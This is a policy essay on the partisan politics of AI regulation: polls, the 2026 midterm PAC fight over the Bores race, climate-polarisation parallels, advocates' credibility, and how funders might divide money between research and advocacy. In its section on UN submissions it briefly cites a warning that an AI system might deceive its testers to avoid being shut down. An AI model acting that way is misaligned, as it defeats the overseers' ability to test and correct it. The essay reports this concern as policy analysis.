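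If Biden's order had made Republican voters keen on AI development, they should already have been keener on it than Democrats in April 2024. The survey can't rule out a smaller effect, since it began almost six months after the order. Its respondents also come from an online panel that doesn't perfectly represent the country, and at 11 a day, there are only about 330 a month across all parties.

Voters disagree less about whether AI needs rules than about how worrying it is. Gallup found in September 2025 that 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline* (2026) also concluded from an October survey of 2,519 adults that AI was "not a polarized issue".

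Polls in 2026 found that majorities in both parties supported AI regulation. Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026) and Fox News (2026) reported national polls in the spring. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reported a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation published *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in July. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) surveyed likely voters in Georgia just before the election.

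| Month | What people supported | Republicans | Democrats | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Regulating AI | 61% | 56% | Axios |
| May | Putting the public interest before innovation | 77% | 83% | Fox News |
| June | A formal government review before the release of the most advanced models | 64% | 76% | Fort Worth Star-Telegram |
| July | A new federal agency to oversee AI | 79% | 85% | Program for Public Consultation |
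| October | More government regulation (Georgia only) | 61% | 82% | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution |

The gap seems to have grown during the campaign, but the questions differ too much to be sure, and Georgia is only one state. A national AP-NORC poll in October found a similar gap on a different question, whether AI was developing too fast. About three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans thought it was, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Most people in both parties still wanted the government to keep AI under human control.

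Voters don't yet think of AI as belonging to either party. In the same poll, few gave either party an advantage in handling it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 24% said she would have done about the same, a larger share than on any other issue in the survey.

Some policies divide voters more. In the Fox News poll, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. This split matters for advocates who want an international agreement to slow AI development. But the Program for Public Consultation found large majorities in both parties for a treaty regulating large-scale AI, so the wording of the question evidently makes a big difference.

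Data centres also divide the parties. In Georgia, 79% of Democrats opposed building more of them, compared with 47% of Republicans, a gap of 32 points against 21 on regulation. In Social Change Lab's trial, the environmental argument increased people's willingness to act on AI the most, so the message that best mobilises people may also be one of the most divisive.

### What politicians think

Politicians disagree more than voters do. NOTUS, a Washington news site, found that views in Congress now largely follow party lines, with most Democrats wanting more rules and most Republicans wanting fewer. In January 2026, *What Washington Says About AGI* found that the members most worried about human extinction were mainly Democrats, although the overall pattern looked mostly like noise.

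Many more members have spoken up since then. *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026) identified 42 senators and 120 representatives in the incoming Congress who had made statements taking catastrophic risk seriously. This is about four times as many members as the AI Policy Network counted in mid-2026, though the two counts used different criteria. Claude did the first round of grading, and Amram then checked nearly all the senators but fewer of the representatives. Even if all 42 senators supported the same bill, it would need 18 more votes to overcome a filibuster.

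The Republican leadership has been the main obstacle. In September 2026 Trump called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and Speaker Mike Johnson warned that hasty regulation would lose the race with China. But Trump has also said he favours kill switches, and the Republican representative Anna Paulina Luna demanded a special session of Congress on AI while Johnson was arguing against one. Some Republicans also helped found the House caucus on AI safety.

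Most Republican voters already support regulating AI, but they haven't got their leaders to do it. Some may not care enough about AI to vote against a politician over it. Still, a Republican leader who decided to support regulation would have less persuading to do than one who backed, say, a carbon tax.

### The Bores race

Two networks of political action committees (PACs), which raise money to influence elections, took opposite sides on AI regulation in the 2026 campaign, but each supports candidates from both parties. A former Democratic congressman and a former Republican one lead Public First, which wants stricter oversight. Leading the Future, which wants light national rules instead of state ones, has a separate arm for each party. The table combines figures from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety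 Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Major backers | Anthropic, Dario Amodei | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg Brockman |
| Money raised, as reported before the election | $80 million | $125 million |
| Spending on the midterms | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races undecided |

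Their biggest fight was in New York's 12th congressional district, where Bores ran in the Democratic primary in June. He had sponsored the RAISE Act, and he also proposed independent safety tests for advanced models and a possible kill switch. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him. PACs that favoured AI safety spent over $19 million to help him, most of it from the Public First network, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*.

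Bores lost the primary to Micah Lasher, as CBS News' *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12* (2026) projected that night. With most of the votes counted, Lasher had 39% and Bores 35%.

It is hard to tell whether the industry's money decided the race. Lasher had the support of Governor Kathy Hochul and of Jerry Nadler, the district's retiring congressman, and Michael Bloomberg put at least $10 million behind his campaign. Bores's chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10% when Leading the Future joined the race in November 2025 to 31% the day before the vote. The attacks may have helped Bores by making him famous, and they drew in much of the money that supported him.

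The contest was a Democratic primary, so it couldn't directly set the two parties against each other. Lasher also wanted tighter control of AI, including a national moratorium on building data centres, and in his victory speech he said he wouldn't take orders from either side's PACs. But Bores blamed his defeat on "oligarchs" who, he said, were also supporting Trump. That message encourages Democrats to see AI companies as Republican allies.

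The result also caused trouble for the winners. After protests from OpenAI's employees, the company's president, Greg Brockman, cancelled a second $25 million donation to Leading the Future. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic funder, said in October that he would not give again. If the group has to rely on Republican donors, staying bipartisan will be harder.

### The November elections

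Democrats did very well in the midterms, and many of them campaigned against AI companies or data centres. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas used anger about data centres to help defeat Republicans. In South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points, Republican senator Darline Graham lost her seat even though committees linked to Leading the Future had spent $4.8 million to help her.

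Much of the industry's wider spending was openly partisan. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million, and Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, in both cases mostly to Republicans. Elon Musk spent about $224 million on Republicans in Texas alone. Together, these donors spent much more than safety advocates did, and their spending ties AI companies to the Republican Party in a way that the PACs' bipartisan structure can't fully offset.

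The companies' reputations began to split along party lines before most of the campaigning, so the largest donations can't have started the split, but they may well have reinforced it. In 2024 OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. By May 2026 the difference was 12 points, according to Axios (2026).

Public First tried to help both parties. Several Republicans it backed lost, while its Democrats did better, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. The new House members it helped elect include the Democrats Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who worked on Colorado's AI law. A PAC can support both parties evenly and still end up with most of its allies in one, especially in a year when that party wins nearly everywhere.

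The two PACs' win rates are a poor guide to their influence. Leading the Future mostly backed candidates in safe seats, and some of those candidates don't share its views. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican governor-elect of Florida, who then endorsed state AI rules that the PAC's funders oppose.

The election could push Republicans toward AI regulation or away from it. They may decide that defending AI companies is unpopular and start to support rules. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that the message about beating China had not worked where the party needed it to. But Democrats are already claiming the result as a mandate. Representative Casar wants the new House majority to protect Americans from "AI billionaires", which gives Republicans a reason to treat AI regulation as a Democratic cause. Democrats would probably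 have gained seats anyway, since the president's party usually loses ground in midterms.

### What happened with climate change

Climate change is the precedent people in this debate most often fear. In 1997 about half of each party's supporters told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats but only two-fifths of Republicans said so.

A campaign by President Clinton's Democratic administration was partly responsible for the partisan divide over global warming. In the autumn of 1997, the administration tried to build public support for the Kyoto climate treaty. For *The Impact of the Fall 1997 Debate about Global Warming on American Public Opinion* (2000), Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser surveyed Americans before and after the campaign. Overall opinion hardly changed, but strong Democrats and strong Republicans moved further apart.

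Later research also emphasises party leaders. In *Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* (2012), Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins compared Americans' concern about climate change from 2002 to 2010 with several possible influences. The economy and politicians' statements and votes had large effects. Media coverage mattered, but it mostly followed the politicians and the economy. Spreading scientific information to the public had very little effect.

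Many Republican voters who doubted climate science seem to have been reacting against Democrats as much as following their own party. *Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2021) found that news reports quoted Democratic politicians on climate change more often than Republican ones, and that Republican voters' doubts tended to grow after coverage of the Democrats. The paper questioned the explanation people often assume, that Republican politicians taught their voters to doubt climate science.

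If AI works the same way, a small group's meetings with congressional staff are unlikely to polarise voters, who never hear about them. A prominent Democrat who makes AI safety a personal cause is more likely to do so. Advocates can't control what such a politician says, but they can choose whether to make that person the face of a campaign.

The climate case also shows the limits of Green-Lowe's remedy, because a single Republican sponsor may not represent many others and can change his mind. In 2003 the Republican senator John McCain and the Democrat Joe Lieberman sponsored a bill to limit greenhouse gas emissions, and it lost by 55 votes to 43. In 2010 another Republican, Lindsey Graham, helped write a climate bill and then withdrew his support before its release.

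Climate laws could still pass despite polarisation. In 2022 Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which included large clean energy subsidies, without any Republican votes. They used reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. Three years later Republicans used the same procedure to cut many of the subsidies. Reconciliation is also unsuitable for most AI safety rules, because the Senate's rules exclude from it provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental.

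The comparison with climate policy is limited because fossil fuels support many jobs in Republican states, and climate policies threatened those jobs directly. AI companies are concentrated in California, and their workers are not a major Republican constituency. Republican voters also started out more worried about AI than Democrats were, so nothing in the party's recent past commits them to trusting the companies.

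### Would it have happened anyway?

The Center for AI Policy's post-mortem argues that AI was entering politics with or without safety advocates. If so, the alternative to advocacy is a political debate about AI without careful advocates, rather than no debate.

Even without advocates, Republicans would probably have become less worried about AI and Democrats more worried. The parties already disagreed about regulating business, companies spent heavily on elections, and data centres raised local fears about electricity and water. Voters' opinions shifted most after the government changed hands in 2024–25, and no AI safety campaign of that period was nearly as large as a presidential election.

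The parties were likely to divide over AI in some way, but that doesn't mean they were bound to divide over catastrophic risk, or as deeply as they have. Advocates could still widen the divide by tying AI safety to an existing quarrel, for example by presenting it as resistance to Trump. They could also narrow it, since Republicans might have heard about these risks only from Democrats if advocates hadn't courted Republican offices.

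Measuring how much advocacy contributes to partisanship would require comparing what happened where advocates campaigned with what would have happened without them. In a hypothetical example, the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' support for AI rules grows from 5 to 15 points in states with a campaign, and from 5 to 12 in similar states without one. The campaign would then account for three of the ten points of growth. Real comparisons are harder because advocates choose states where they expect to win. Choosing states at random would avoid that problem, and ControlAI could do the same with legislators.

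A survey experiment would be cheaper. Researchers could describe the same AI bill to four random groups of voters, naming no sponsor to the first group and telling the second that an AI safety group supports the bill, the third that it has a Democratic sponsor, and the fourth that it has a sponsor from each party. If Democrats and Republicans differed more in their support for the bill in the second group than in the first, that would suggest that the safety group's name itself divides people. The fourth group's responses would test Green-Lowe's remedy. *Psychological Barriers to Bipartisan Public Support for Climate Policy* (2018), by Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman, reports similar experiments, in which Democrats and Republicans both supported a climate policy more when they thought their own party had proposed it.

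Researchers could also use regular polls to look for changes after a big campaign. For Athena Insights' *Americans on AI*, the research organisation NORC asks 1,000 to 2,000 adults the same questions every two weeks. If a wave includes 650 supporters of each party, the gap between the parties would have to change by about eight points from one wave to the next for the change to clearly exceed random error. Comparing four combined waves from before a campaign with four from after it would lower this threshold to about four points. But other news from the same weeks could still explain the change.

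No published study appears to have made any of these comparisons for AI advocacy. Jones's daily survey comes closest, but it tracks voters through a change of government, and the safety groups were campaigning both before and after the change.

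## Does advocacy cost researchers trust and access?

A researcher who campaigns for a law may find that people stop treating her findings as neutral. If this happens often, research and advocacy should be in separate organisations. If it is rare, one organisation can do both more cheaply.

### Honest brokers and issue advocates

In his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*, which he summarises in *SERIES*, the political scientist Roger Pielke described the choice between being an issue advocate and being an honest broker. An issue advocate tries to narrow decision-makers' options, often to one, while an honest broker tries to clarify the options and sometimes adds new ones. Pielke compares the broker to a travel website, which shows people where they could go without telling them where they should. On AI, an issue advocate might press Congress to license advanced models, whereas an honest broker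 would compare licensing with audits, disclosure rules and doing nothing.

Experts can also act as science arbiters, who answer factual questions for decision-makers. The *International AI Safety Report* comes close to this role because it reviews evidence and makes no recommendations.

Pielke thinks a healthy democracy needs advocates, but he objects to "stealth" advocates, who hide a political aim behind apparently neutral science. In the book, he warns that advocacy often takes this form and threatens to crowd out honest brokers. He also doubts that one person can be an honest broker on a contested issue, because everyone has biases and nobody knows everything relevant. He would give the job to committees with good links to policymakers.

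Some scholars think even this asks for too much neutrality. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, published by the Society for Social Studies of Science (4S), favours Charles Lindblom's idea of a "thoughtful partisan". Such an analyst admits that her work serves some values more than others, but tries to help people solve a problem instead of narrowing their choices. That probably describes many AI governance researchers better than "honest broker" does, since many entered the field because they already thought AI was dangerous.

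### Experiments on scientists' credibility

John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University ran the best-known experiment on this question in 2014 and published it in 2017. According to The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public’s trust?*, they showed over 1,200 American adults the biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts. The posts covered six degrees of advocacy, from stating a finding about carbon dioxide levels to calling for a specific policy, such as limiting emissions from coal power stations. Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* reports that Wilson's credibility hardly changed, and neither did that of scientists in general. Only a call for more nuclear power stations reduced his credibility, and the drop was slight.

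This suggests that people react to the policy more than to the act of advocating. Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Controversy matters* with 2,453 Americans. Participants read a newspaper article by Wilson about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change, in which he either gave only the facts or added a mild or controversial proposal. For flu, the mild proposal was signs about hand washing, and the controversial one was mandatory yearly flu shots for everyone.

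Proposing compulsory flu shots lowered Wilson's score by 0.38 points on an eight-point credibility scale. A controversial proposal about severe weather raised his score by 0.26, and mild proposals about severe weather and climate change raised it by almost 0.3. The other four proposals made no clear difference. Readers' beliefs about his motives, especially about whether he wanted to serve the public, partly explained these results.

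Protest seems to be slightly riskier. Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism*, asked 491 Americans to compare an environmental scientist who gave public lectures with one who went to rallies and wrote to politicians. The participants rated the activist a little less competent and more hypocritical, but no less persuasive. In a second study, 636 people rated a scientist who had taken part in civil disobedience as less competent than one who only taught and did research, and they trusted the activist's field less.

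The effect in the first study was about 0.15 standard deviations, enough to move an average scientist down to about the 44th percentile. Kotcher's experiment had roughly 200 people for each version of the post, so it could easily have missed a loss that small. The activist in the first study also said there was no strong divide between research and activism, which may have put readers off more than the rallies did.

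In *Out of the labs and into the streets*, Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025) told 2,856 Americans about a climate protest. Participants found a scientist who joined the protest no less credible than one who only endorsed it. Because both scientists supported the protest, the comparison can't show whether support itself had already reduced their credibility. Their support also didn't turn participants against oil and gas drilling, which the protest opposed.

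The biggest losses of trust came when *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in October 2020. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) had 4,260 Americans read about either the endorsement or the journal's new visual design. Among Trump supporters, reading about the endorsement reduced trust in *Nature*'s knowledge by 0.85 standard deviations and in its impartiality by 0.63. Zhang then offered everyone articles on how well vaccines worked against new Covid variants. About 23% of the Trump supporters who had read about the endorsement asked for *Nature*'s article, compared with 37% of those who had not. The endorsement raised Biden supporters' trust in the journal only slightly, and there was little sign that it changed anyone's opinion of the candidates.

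Scientists who post about politics online run a similar risk. In experiments reported in *Politicized scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg asked 4,000 Americans and 135 journalists to rate invented academics with different political views. The neutral academics were rated most credible, and the others lost more credibility the more political their posts were.

### Why the results differ

Zhang attributes the difference between his result and Kotcher's to the degree of advocacy, since telling people how to vote goes further than recommending a policy. This is plausible, because an endorsement can offend people who agree with the endorser on the issue but dislike other things the candidate stands for.

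But the two experiments differed in other ways. Kotcher invented an individual scientist, while Zhang used a famous journal that many people expected to be impartial. Surprise mattered, because Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure there had been one. Zhang also didn't test whether *Nature* would have lost less trust if it had criticised Trump's record without endorsing a candidate. And he measured trust only once, so the loss may have faded.

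A governance researcher who recommends incident reporting is in much the same position as Dr Wilson when he makes one of his mild proposals, and probably risks little. Someone who campaigns for a permanent ban on superintelligence risks more. An institute that endorsed a candidate like Alex Bores would risk the most, though American institutes that are 501(c)(3)s can't legally endorse candidates.

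These experiments are an imperfect guide because none was about AI and nearly all measured the public's trust, while governance researchers depend more on officials and other researchers. *Advocacy*, a 2025 study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, treats credibility with colleagues as a separate worry, because colleagues may doubt an advocate's objectivity even if the public doesn't. No comparable experiment seems to have measured the trust of the officials who decide whom to invite to meetings.

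### Access to international institutions

The evidence about officials is mostly anecdotal. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Segerie writes that international institutions have a "glass ceiling" for groups that only advocate. He thinks CeSIA, his think tank, gets into technical and diplomatic meetings partly because officials see it as a serious organisation.

He doesn't describe any institution turning an advocacy group away, and CeSIA's experience suggests that a mixed organisation can keep its access. It is helping the EU's AI Office develop tests for harmful manipulation, and it has privately briefed three major international institutions on loss of control. But CeSIA was fairly discreet in public until recently, so its experience may not apply to a more outspoken group.

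Some of the resistance is to the subject of very powerful AI rather than to advocacy. After the AI summit in Delhi, Dean Ball reported that people in global policy circles considered it impolite to talk about such systems and saw "AGI" as an American imperialist idea. A strictly neutral researcher would meet the same reaction. Ball still changed some minds there with a report in hand. Segerie sees the episode as a reason to have advocates who are independent of American AI companies.

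### What organisations leave out in public

Fear of losing access can make organisations hide what they think. Segerie says staff at some think tanks talk freely to him about existential risk, but almost all of those think tanks obscure the subject in public.

CeSIA also took the page about risks off its website to look more institutional, which Segerie now considers a mistake. One reader urged him to put the risks back, because an official who heard about extinction in a meeting and found nothing about it on the website might decide that it wasn't a serious concern. Segerie replied that the website was mainly meant to help CeSIA gain access and that 99% of CeSIA's impact came from other work, so restoring the risks page wasn't a priority.

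His most striking example is a joint submission to an international consultation by about ten civil society organisations. Most of them had signed a public call for "red lines", things that AI systems must never do or be used for. The submission repeatedly mentioned "unacceptable risks" but named none, not even cyberattacks. The organisations wanted it to help them gain access to officials, and worried that officials who disagreed about one risk would dismiss the whole submission. Segerie spent two weeks deciding whether CeSIA should sign. He asked the others to name the risks, and when they didn't, CeSIA sent its own submission.

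He calls the other groups' choice defensible, and he agrees that an advocate doesn't have to describe the worst risks at a first meeting. But he thinks a recommendation is fragile if officials accept it without knowing the reason for it, because nobody in the office can defend it when it becomes inconvenient.

Green-Lowe sees a different problem with keeping quiet. Politicians who believe a group is an ordinary think tank have no special reason to call it in an AI emergency, and those who aren't convinced will think it dishonest. A group that hides its main concern while presenting itself as neutral also resembles Pielke's stealth advocate.

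An organisation can take a middle course by inviting guests to air views it doesn't adopt, although officials may still judge it by those guests. AI Safety Connect, which organises events alongside international AI summits, invites blunt speakers. One of them, Roman Yampolskiy, puts the chance of doom at 99.999%, and some policymakers reportedly left shaken.

### Counting the UN submissions

Segerie's team searched 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance to find out how often organisations mention these risks. Only one contained the word "takeover". A reader thought this result was misleading and had Claude check each submission for concerns about loss of control, however they were worded. Segerie then looked for submissions that described the danger in existential terms.

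| Who counted | What they looked for | Submissions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segerie | "cyber" | 518 | 34% |
| Segerie | "superintelligence" | 15 | 1% |
| Segerie | "takeover" | 1 | 0.1% |
| Reader, using Claude | Loss of control, catastrophic misalignment or similar | 108 | 7% |
| Segerie, using Claude | Extinction, human disempowerment or uncontrollable superintelligence | About 9 | 0.6% |

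The counts differ mainly because they measure different things. The African Union warned in its submission that an AI system might deceive its testers to avoid being shut down. That is a concern about loss of control, but it can be raised without using the word "takeover" or discussing the end of humanity. The keyword search also exaggerated the contrast with cyber risk, because "cyber" appears in common words like "cybersecurity".

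Segerie agreed that searching for "takeover" was too narrow and added the 7% figure to his essay. His last count may be slightly low, because he looked at only 64 submissions that his own software had flagged. If the reader's 108 submissions mentioned existential danger at the same rate, the total would be about 15, or 1%. Claude may also have misread some submissions in either count.

So a noticeable minority of submissions raised loss of control, and very few mentioned extinction. Segerie takes the low figure for extinction as a sign of self-censorship, but it could equally mean that most of the organisations weren't worried about extinction, since the consultation attracted groups with all kinds of interests. A better test would count how many submissions mention extinction among organisations whose staff say in an anonymous survey that they fear it. The joint submission is stronger evidence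 of self-censorship, because Segerie knew what some of the organisations believed.

### Separate organisations

Segerie proposes dividing the work in response to the glass ceiling. He says established policy fields have both insiders, who keep officials' trust, and outsiders, who pressure officials in public. With this division, the risk of losing access affects who should advocate, but not how much advocacy the whole field needs. Pielke similarly wants each of his roles to be well filled.

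Separating research from advocacy would probably reduce but not eliminate the damage from an unpopular campaign. In Zhang's experiment, *Nature*'s endorsement also lowered Trump supporters' trust in American scientists generally by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the drop in their trust in *Nature* itself. The spillover might be worse in AI governance, where there are few organisations and many share funders.

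The most obvious drawback of splitting an organisation is duplicated administrative work. Segerie's figures of 500 people and 45 organisations imply an average of 11 people per organisation. If two of the 11 handle management and accounts, nine are left for research and advocacy. If the organisation then splits and each half needs two administrators, seven are left, a loss of 22%. A large institute would lose a much smaller share.

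Separating researchers from advocates can also make both worse at their work. An advocate negotiating an amendment may need a technical answer within hours, and a researcher who never meets officials may study questions that no official is asking. Segerie finds that people with technical backgrounds often do well in advocacy when they work alongside colleagues who know the institutions. This collaboration is easier to arrange within one organisation.

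Separating research and advocacy into different organisations can also look like concealment. In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI policy fellows in congressional offices through a separate organisation, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy had published its grants to Horizon, but critics still portrayed the arrangement as a billionaire's network gaining influence over Congress. A research institute and a campaign group with the same main funder could expect similar criticism, especially if neither had disclosed the connection.

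Experiments in *Values in environmental research* (2017) suggest that scientists may also lose credibility by disclosing their values, depending partly on whether the audience shares them. But Zhang's finding about surprise suggests that people react worse to an allegiance they didn't expect. Two organisations with a common funder should therefore say so early, on both their websites. The research group also needs the freedom to publish findings that embarrass the campaign, because people tend to trust someone who speaks against their own interest.

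For most governance research groups, the evidence doesn't justify separating research from advocacy completely. These groups can recommend specific policies, explain them to officials and name the risks that worry them, as long as they are open about their aims. The case for separation is much stronger when a group wants to support candidates or organise civil disobedience. It is also strong for bodies like the panel behind the *International AI Safety Report*, which are useful mainly because governments that disagree about policy can all accept their account of the evidence.

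## What should decide how the money is divided?

A donor with another $1 million for AI governance should give it to whoever would achieve the most with it. The marginal return is what the next dollar or hire achieves, and it can differ a lot from the average return on everything spent so far. A lobbying group may have an excellent record and still gain little from a tenth lobbyist if the first nine have already met every official willing to see them.

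The division of money should depend on whether one more advocate would achieve more than one more researcher. Having three or four researchers per advocate therefore doesn't by itself show that advocacy needs more money. Several people assist each surgeon in an operating theatre, and that doesn't mean some of them should be operating instead.

### Green-Lowe's multiplier argument

Green-Lowe thinks one more advocate would achieve much more than one more researcher, and he uses an analogy to explain why. Suppose a construction crew has a year to build as many houses as it can on 300 acres. A crew of 1,000 should have one worker survey the land full time, because a neat layout helps everyone else, but a crew of two shouldn't, because the one remaining carpenter can't build enough houses in a year for the layout to matter. Support work multiplies what the core team does, so it is worth more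 when the core team is larger.

He regards advocates as the core team in AI governance because they press governments to change developers' incentives, and he sees researchers as their support. He concludes that having three researchers for every advocate is backwards.

Some invented numbers make the argument easier to judge. Suppose one more researcher would make every advocate 1% more effective. In a field with 56 advocates, she would add about as much as half an advocate, so the field should hire an advocate instead. In a field with 200, she would add as much as two. If she made each advocate 3% more effective, she would add as much as 1.7 advocates even in the field with 56. Green-Lowe doesn't estimate this percentage. In his other examples, such as four piano tuners for one pianist, extra support obviously adds very little.

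He also assumes that research pays off only through the advocates now working in the United States. But campaigners in California, Brussels and Ottawa can all use the same paper on incident reporting, and so can their successors. Segerie's figures imply about 100 advocates worldwide, so a researcher who made all of them 1% more effective would add about as much as one more advocate. However, reuse in later years is worth less if dangerous AI arrives soon, and Green-Lowe lists eleven "orphaned" policies that still have no advocate, often after several years.

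Officials and companies also use research directly. METR helped AI developers write their safety policies, and Governor Newsom's expert panel gave California's legislators a template for SB 53. Green-Lowe suspects that many researchers overestimate this kind of influence. He suggests they ask which officials they spoke to this month, and what those officials will now do differently. Both researchers and advocates should have to pass this test.

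The multiplier argument is weakest when a proposal would do harm, because more advocates then do more damage and a study that stops a bigger campaign prevents more of it. Green-Lowe thinks harm is unlikely from the policies he favours, which would give a company reason to consult someone else, such as an insurer, an auditor or a regulator, before it released a billion-dollar model. He estimates that a strict version would cost the government $60 million a year and the industry $1 billion. He compares this with a 0.1% chance of saving a billion lives, which is worth $1 trillion if each life is worth $1 million.

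The arithmetic is correct, but the 0.1% is an assumption. A research project would look just as good to someone who assumed it had the same chance of saving a billion people. The calculation is a reason to spend money on AI governance, but a donor can't use it to choose between research and advocacy.

### A simple model

A standard formula from economics shows what the two sides would have to believe. It is only an illustration, since nobody knows whether AI governance follows it:

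Output = A^a × R^(1−a)

A is the number of advocates and R is the number of researchers. The exponent a, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly output depends on advocates. If a is 0.5, 10% more advocates raise output by about 5%. Each extra advocate or researcher adds less than the one before, and a field with only advocates or only researchers produces no output.

In this model, the best share of people to employ as advocates equals a. Green-Lowe counted 55.75 advocates and 202.5 researchers (in full-time equivalents), so advocates made up 22% of the field. That split is ideal if a is 0.22. The table shows how much output would change with the same number of people but a different split.

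| Advocates | Researchers | If a = 0.25 | If a = 0.5 | If a = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 194 | +0.3% | +5% | +10% |
| 86 | 173 | −1% | +14% | +33% |
| 129 | 129 | −12% | +22% | +68% |
| 194 | 65 | −42% | +5% | +91% |

If a is 0.25, the best split is 65 advocates to 194 researchers, and reaching it would raise output by less than 1%. If a is 0.5, the two groups should be equal, and output would rise by about 22%. If a is 0.75, there should be three advocates for every researcher, and output would nearly double. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Segerie asks for between one and three advocates per researcher, which implies that a is between 0.5 and 0.75. The 2025 split would be the best one if a were about 0.22. People who disagree about the ratio are therefore disagreeing about the value of a, which nobody has measured.

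The second row of the table is the most useful for a funder who doesn't know a. Moving 30 people into advocacy loses about 1% if a is 0.25 and gains 14% or 33% if a is higher. Moving 138 people, as in the last row, would cause a very large loss if a turned out to be low. A moderate shift is therefore fairly safe but not risk-free, since moving 30 people would lose about 10% if a were only 0.1.

Segerie's view that persuasion takes repetition is a reason to doubt this advice. He complains that funders treat a second group with the same message as redundant. If he is right, the second and third advocates may achieve more than the first, whereas the model assumes they achieve less. A small grant could then fail where one four times as large would have succeeded, and a funder who started cautiously might give up too soon.

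He also expects AI to do more of the research but not to get people to agree, so he thinks advocacy will become more important. But in the model, if AI doubles what each researcher produces, advocates achieve more because they have better material, and the best split of people stays the same. The balance should shift towards advocates only if the field can get the research it needs without hiring people to do it, or if more research stops being useful.

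A funder could run an experiment to learn something about a. It could choose 20 state proposals of similar importance, pay for a lobbyist for ten of them, chosen at random, and an extra policy analyst for each of the other ten, and compare how far the proposals got after two years. Reviewers who didn't know which help each proposal had received could also judge whether the final text would reduce risk. Twenty proposals would give only a rough answer, because most bills fail anyway, but that would still be better than guessing a by counting job titles.

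### What a funder should find out

Until someone runs such an experiment, a funder has to judge each grant by more specific questions.

**Would further research change the proposal?** A funder can ask experts whether they support a particular clause and which realistic findings would change their minds. If nearly all of them would support incident reporting whatever a study found, the study would do little to guide that decision. They may disagree far more about where to set a capability threshold, in which case research could help.

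The independent researcher Michael Dickens wrote *AI Safety Landscape & Strategic Gaps* (2025) for the think tank Rethink Priorities. He thinks people already have some idea of how to regulate AI safety, so more policy research would be valuable but probably has diminishing returns. He gives a different argument for his personal donations in *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025). There he writes that nobody knows how to write safety rules that would prevent extinction, so governments should ban superintelligent AI until someone proves it safe. People who agree that nobody knows how to write such rules can still disagree about whether to fund research. Dickens doesn't expect the campaign for a ban to succeed, but he thinks it has a better chance than the alternatives.

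**How soon would the work reduce risk?** Dickens says researchers would ideally spend 10 to 20 years developing the field, agree on the best policies and then campaign for them. But he put the chance of transformative AI (AI that radically changes society) within five years at between 25% and 75%. A funder can allow for this by asking each applicant when the work should start to reduce risk. Suppose a research programme needs ten years, and there is a 50% chance that transformative AI arrives before then and makes it useless. That halves the programme's expected value, while a two-year campaign might lose only a tenth of its value.

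If timelines are short, briefing the officials and companies who could act in an emergency may be a better use of money than lobbying for a new law, which can take years to pass and come into force. A three-month study that answers a question a regulator is asking now may also be better.

**What would otherwise go undone?** An extra dollar often does more good in neglected work because people do the easiest and most useful things first. Dickens's rule of thumb is that the value of the next dollar halves each time total spending doubles. The model above has the same property, so his rule leaves the same number unknown. Rethink Priorities' summary of his report estimates that work on implementing safety ideas gets less than 10% as much money as research. Under his rule, the next dollar would therefore do more good in advocacy as long as advocacy matters at least a tenth as much as research.

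But work can also be neglected because it isn't very effective, so a funder needs to see what is going undone. Green-Lowe says that in December 2024 he met with at least five congressional offices that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. In April 2025, the director of a representative's district office asked him for material to help explain what a data centre was. Correcting these misunderstandings didn't require new research. He also says advocacy groups were skipping meetings with important politicians because they had nobody to send.

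These stories show that one more advocate could still do useful work in early 2025. Since then, politicians have heard much more about AI, and funders have more money. A funder today should therefore ask which politicians' offices still haven't had a meeting about AI and which useful studies have no one to do them.

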